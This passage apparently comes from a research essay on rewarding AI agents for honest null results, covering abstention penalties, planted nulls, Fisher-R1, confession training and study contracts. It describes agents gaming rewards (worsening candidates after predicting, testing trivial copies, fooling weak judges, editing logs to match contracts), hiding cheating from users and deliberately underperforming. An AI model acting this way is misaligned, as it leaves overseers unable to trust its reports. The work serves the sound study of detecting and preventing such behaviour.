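This makes risky ideas less attractive. Suppose an idea is equally likely to gain 10 points or nothing. The best prediction is 5, and the uncertainty adds 25 to the average squared error. With k at 0.2, the added penalty is 5 points, which cancels the expected gain. If the agent can still edit the candidate after making its prediction, it may increase its reward by making the candidate worse. With the same k, this happens once the gain exceeds the prediction by more than 2.5 points. The candidate must therefore be final before the agent makes its prediction.

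This combined reward is a proposal too. The closest evidence comes from question answering, where researchers have trained models to state their confidence or decline to answer.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that under such grading, guessing always has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, the source of the bug reports in FixedBench.

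The paper proposes telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. This is the same as the first calculation in this section when the check catches every false claim (q = 1) and a null result earns no reward (r = 0).

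In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models still hardly ever abstained, and they made about as many errors as before. In FixedBench, by contrast, a prompt that allowed the agent to make no changes worked well, possibly because the prompt also specified what to check, while a penalty leaves the model to judge its own confidence.

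Training with the penalty reduced wrong answers. On hard logic puzzles, a small model trained without a penalty got about 15% of its answers wrong. With a penalty of 1, fewer than 2% were wrong, and the model abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. On competition maths, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while the share of right answers fell by only about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems.

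With a penalty of 20 for wrong answers, the model trained on logic puzzles abstained on everything. A model that is right 85% of the time scores higher by always answering than by always abstaining only if the penalty is below 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. It can do better than both by answering only when it is nearly certain, but it has to learn this before it stops answering. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles after about 80 training steps, then its abstention rate fell to about 10%.

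Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis explains why recovery can fail. The form of reinforcement learning used in both studies compares several answers to the same problem. If every answer is "I don't know", there is nothing to compare, and the model stops learning from that problem. A reward that favors null reports too strongly can therefore leave a model stuck giving them.

Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their method with a model that was trained to state its confidence as a number and answered only when that number was above a threshold. The two did equally well when the scoring did not penalize errors, but training with the penalty gave better results when it did. This is weak evidence against using forecasts in improvement loops, because an answer is either right or wrong, while a gain has a size that a forecast can convey.

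Abstaining also differs from reporting a null. "I don't know" makes no claim about the world, but "nothing improved" can be false.

### Planted nulls and Fisher-R1

A planted null is a test task where the developer knows the correct answer is "no improvement". The shuffled datasets and FixedBench's already repaired programs are examples. A developer could also use a grid of settings after checking that none beats the default.

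Planted nulls raise q because the developer can identify every false claim on them. If a quarter of the tasks with nothing to find are planted, and the agent can't recognise them, a false claim has at least a 25% chance of being caught, even if nobody checks the other tasks. The scheme fails if the agent learns to recognise planted tasks and is honest only on those.

*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to a training experiment with both planted nulls and planted effects. The researchers trained a model to analyse a dataset, calculate a p-value and decide whether to reject the hypothesis that there is no effect. A program generated 8,642 practice tasks with no effect, a borderline effect or a medium one, and ran a suitable statistical test on each to get the correct answer.

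The model first learned from 3,851 worked analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then trained with reinforcement learning. The reward depended 90% on how close its p-value was to the correct one and 10% on whether it made the right decision. An accurate null result received the same reward as an accurate discovery.

The reward compares two p-values by converting each into a z-score, and it shrinks exponentially as the difference between the z-scores grows. In one test problem, researchers had asked whether therapy by phone reduced depression among older people in India, and the correct p-value was 0.876. An agent that reported 0.04 would receive a reward of about 0.14 out of 1.

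An agent that skipped the analysis, ran some trivial code and always reported a p-value of 0.5 would still earn about 0.69 on average on tasks with no effect, where correct p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It would earn only about 0.04 on a task with a correct p-value of 0.0001, so the mix of tasks makes the analysis worthwhile.

Miao and colleagues tested the result on P-Bench, their set of 425 problems from economics, biology and medicine. The table shows the percentage of attempts that reached the right decision and the percentage that also had an accurate p-value.

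| Model | Easy: right decision | Easy: accurate p-value too | Hard: right decision | Hard: accurate p-value too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.4 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 13.2 |
| Fisher-R1-7B | 87.0 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 23.7 |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9 | 64.7 | 58.3 | 30.5 |

The training made the small models better at statistics. In one problem about tumours, GPT-5.4 identified a few extreme values but used a method sensitive to them, and reported an effect that wasn't there. Fisher-R1 used a rank-based method and correctly found no significant effect.

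The results are less informative about honest null reports because Miao and colleagues don't separate problems with a real effect from problems without one. A reader can't tell whether the model makes fewer false discoveries or misses fewer real effects. Much of the gain came from fewer operational failures. In one comparison over all 425 problems, these fell from 185 with the original 7B model to 36 with Fisher-R1-7B, while errors in choosing a method fell from 50 to 29.

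Each problem also asked about a single hypothesis chosen by someone else. An improvement loop searches through many candidates and has to account for that search when judging the results, which neither the training nor the benchmark covered. A fuller test would give agents whole search tasks, some with a planted improvement and some with none, and report how often they claim a false improvement and how often they miss a real one.

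### A null report with its resolution

A developer could also reward a null report only if it states the smallest gain the experiment could reliably have detected.

In the earlier paired comparison on 100 tasks, the resolution was almost 8 points. A resolution of 2 points would take about 1,600 tasks. The developer could require a 2-point resolution in advance and give no reward for a null result from a weaker test. This would also discourage agents from settling on a conclusion too early, as one did in the open-ended research experiments when it generalized from a few small failed tests and claimed that an approach could not work.

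An agent could game this by testing trivial changes precisely. An exact copy of the incumbent that gives the same answers has a measured gain of zero with no error, so its resolution looks perfect. The developer needs planted improvements to show that the agent proposes serious candidates, and a separate program should calculate the resolution so that the agent can't understate it. This design is a proposal, although its statistical parts are standard.

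### Rewarding confessions separately

Agents often leave problems they know about out of their reports. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a preregistered study of impossible coding tasks, three models clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of the 264 episodes in which they cheated.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for reporting honestly on its own work. After its main answer, the model writes a second report, called a confession, in which it lists its instructions, states whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty. An admission can't lower the reward for the main answer, so the model can keep the reward it got by cheating and get more for admitting it.

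OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke bad behaviour. On average across these tests, the model broke an instruction and did not confess it 4.4% of the time. In another experiment, a weak judge graded both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly every violation.

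A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains why the same judge might work for the confession but not for the original task. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem succeeds 10% of the time and a trick fools the judge 50% of the time. The trick then earns more reward on average. In the confession, denying the trick may also work 50% of the time, but an honest admission is easy to make and easy for the judge to confirm. If it convinces the judge more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

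The follow-up also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Overall, the model became much more likely to say that its bad behaviour had broken an instruction. Results seemed to get worse on a test of whether models deliberately underperform, mostly in borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why.

A confession could help when an agent has rerun one recipe with different seeds and kept the best result, because the agent knows what it did, but not when it mistakes a lucky score for a real gain. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what the developer asks about but not to problems nobody thought of, so the developers of an improvement loop would have to ask the agent how many runs it made and how it chose among them.

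The main risk is that developers start penalising the behaviour a model confesses to, which would give the model a reason to stop confessing. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions could lose their value in this way. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises another concern, that confession training could affect the model's performance because it changes the same weights the model uses for its normal work. That paper instead trains the honest reporter as a separate add-on, which is switched off while the model does its main task.

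There is good early evidence that confessions get models to admit when they have broken instructions, but OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, and it is untested for null results.

### Study contracts

A developer could also reward an agent for completing an agreed study, whatever the result. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) proposes study contracts for this purpose. Before the agent runs anything, a human approves a contract listing the question, the data, the versions to compare, the measure of success, the planned runs and the widest claim the study could support. The agent can propose changes to the contract but can't approve them. As with registered reports, approval comes before anyone knows the result.

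The contract fixes the number of planned runs. If the agent planned 24 runs and 20 succeeded, the final record must account for all 24, and repeating a failed run doesn't add to the total. Someone who sees only the 20 successful results may find nothing wrong with them. The contract can also list acceptable changes of plan in advance, so the agent can still adapt to what it finds.

Waks and Glocker tested whether reviewers need the contract to find faults. They built eight pairs of study records, each with a sound version and a version with one planted fault. A program that compared the records with the contracts found all eight faults and raised no false alarms. Eighteen language models, which did not see the full contracts, flagged 104 of the 144 faulty cases. They declared none of the other 40 sound, but either abstained or gave no usable answer.

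The models' success depended on the kind of fault. Between 16 and 18 of them noticed contradictions within a record, such as two versions that had received unequal amounts of training. Only one noticed that a required result was missing, and only two noticed that the record didn't say how the data had been split. An agent that leaves out a failed experiment creates the same kind of gap.

The program had an advantage in the comparison because it had both the contract and a rule written for each fault. The study doesn't show whether the models would have done as well with the same information. The test was also small, with eight pairs written by the researchers. Waks and Glocker haven't tried the contracts as a reward in a working improvement loop.

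They expect that an agent rewarded for approved claims might propose narrow studies that are easy to complete. An agent that can edit the contract or the log of its runs could also change one to match the other. To test for the first problem, they suggest setting a demanding research question in advance, keeping a record of every attempt, and measuring the scientific value of the result separately from whether the agent fulfilled the contract.
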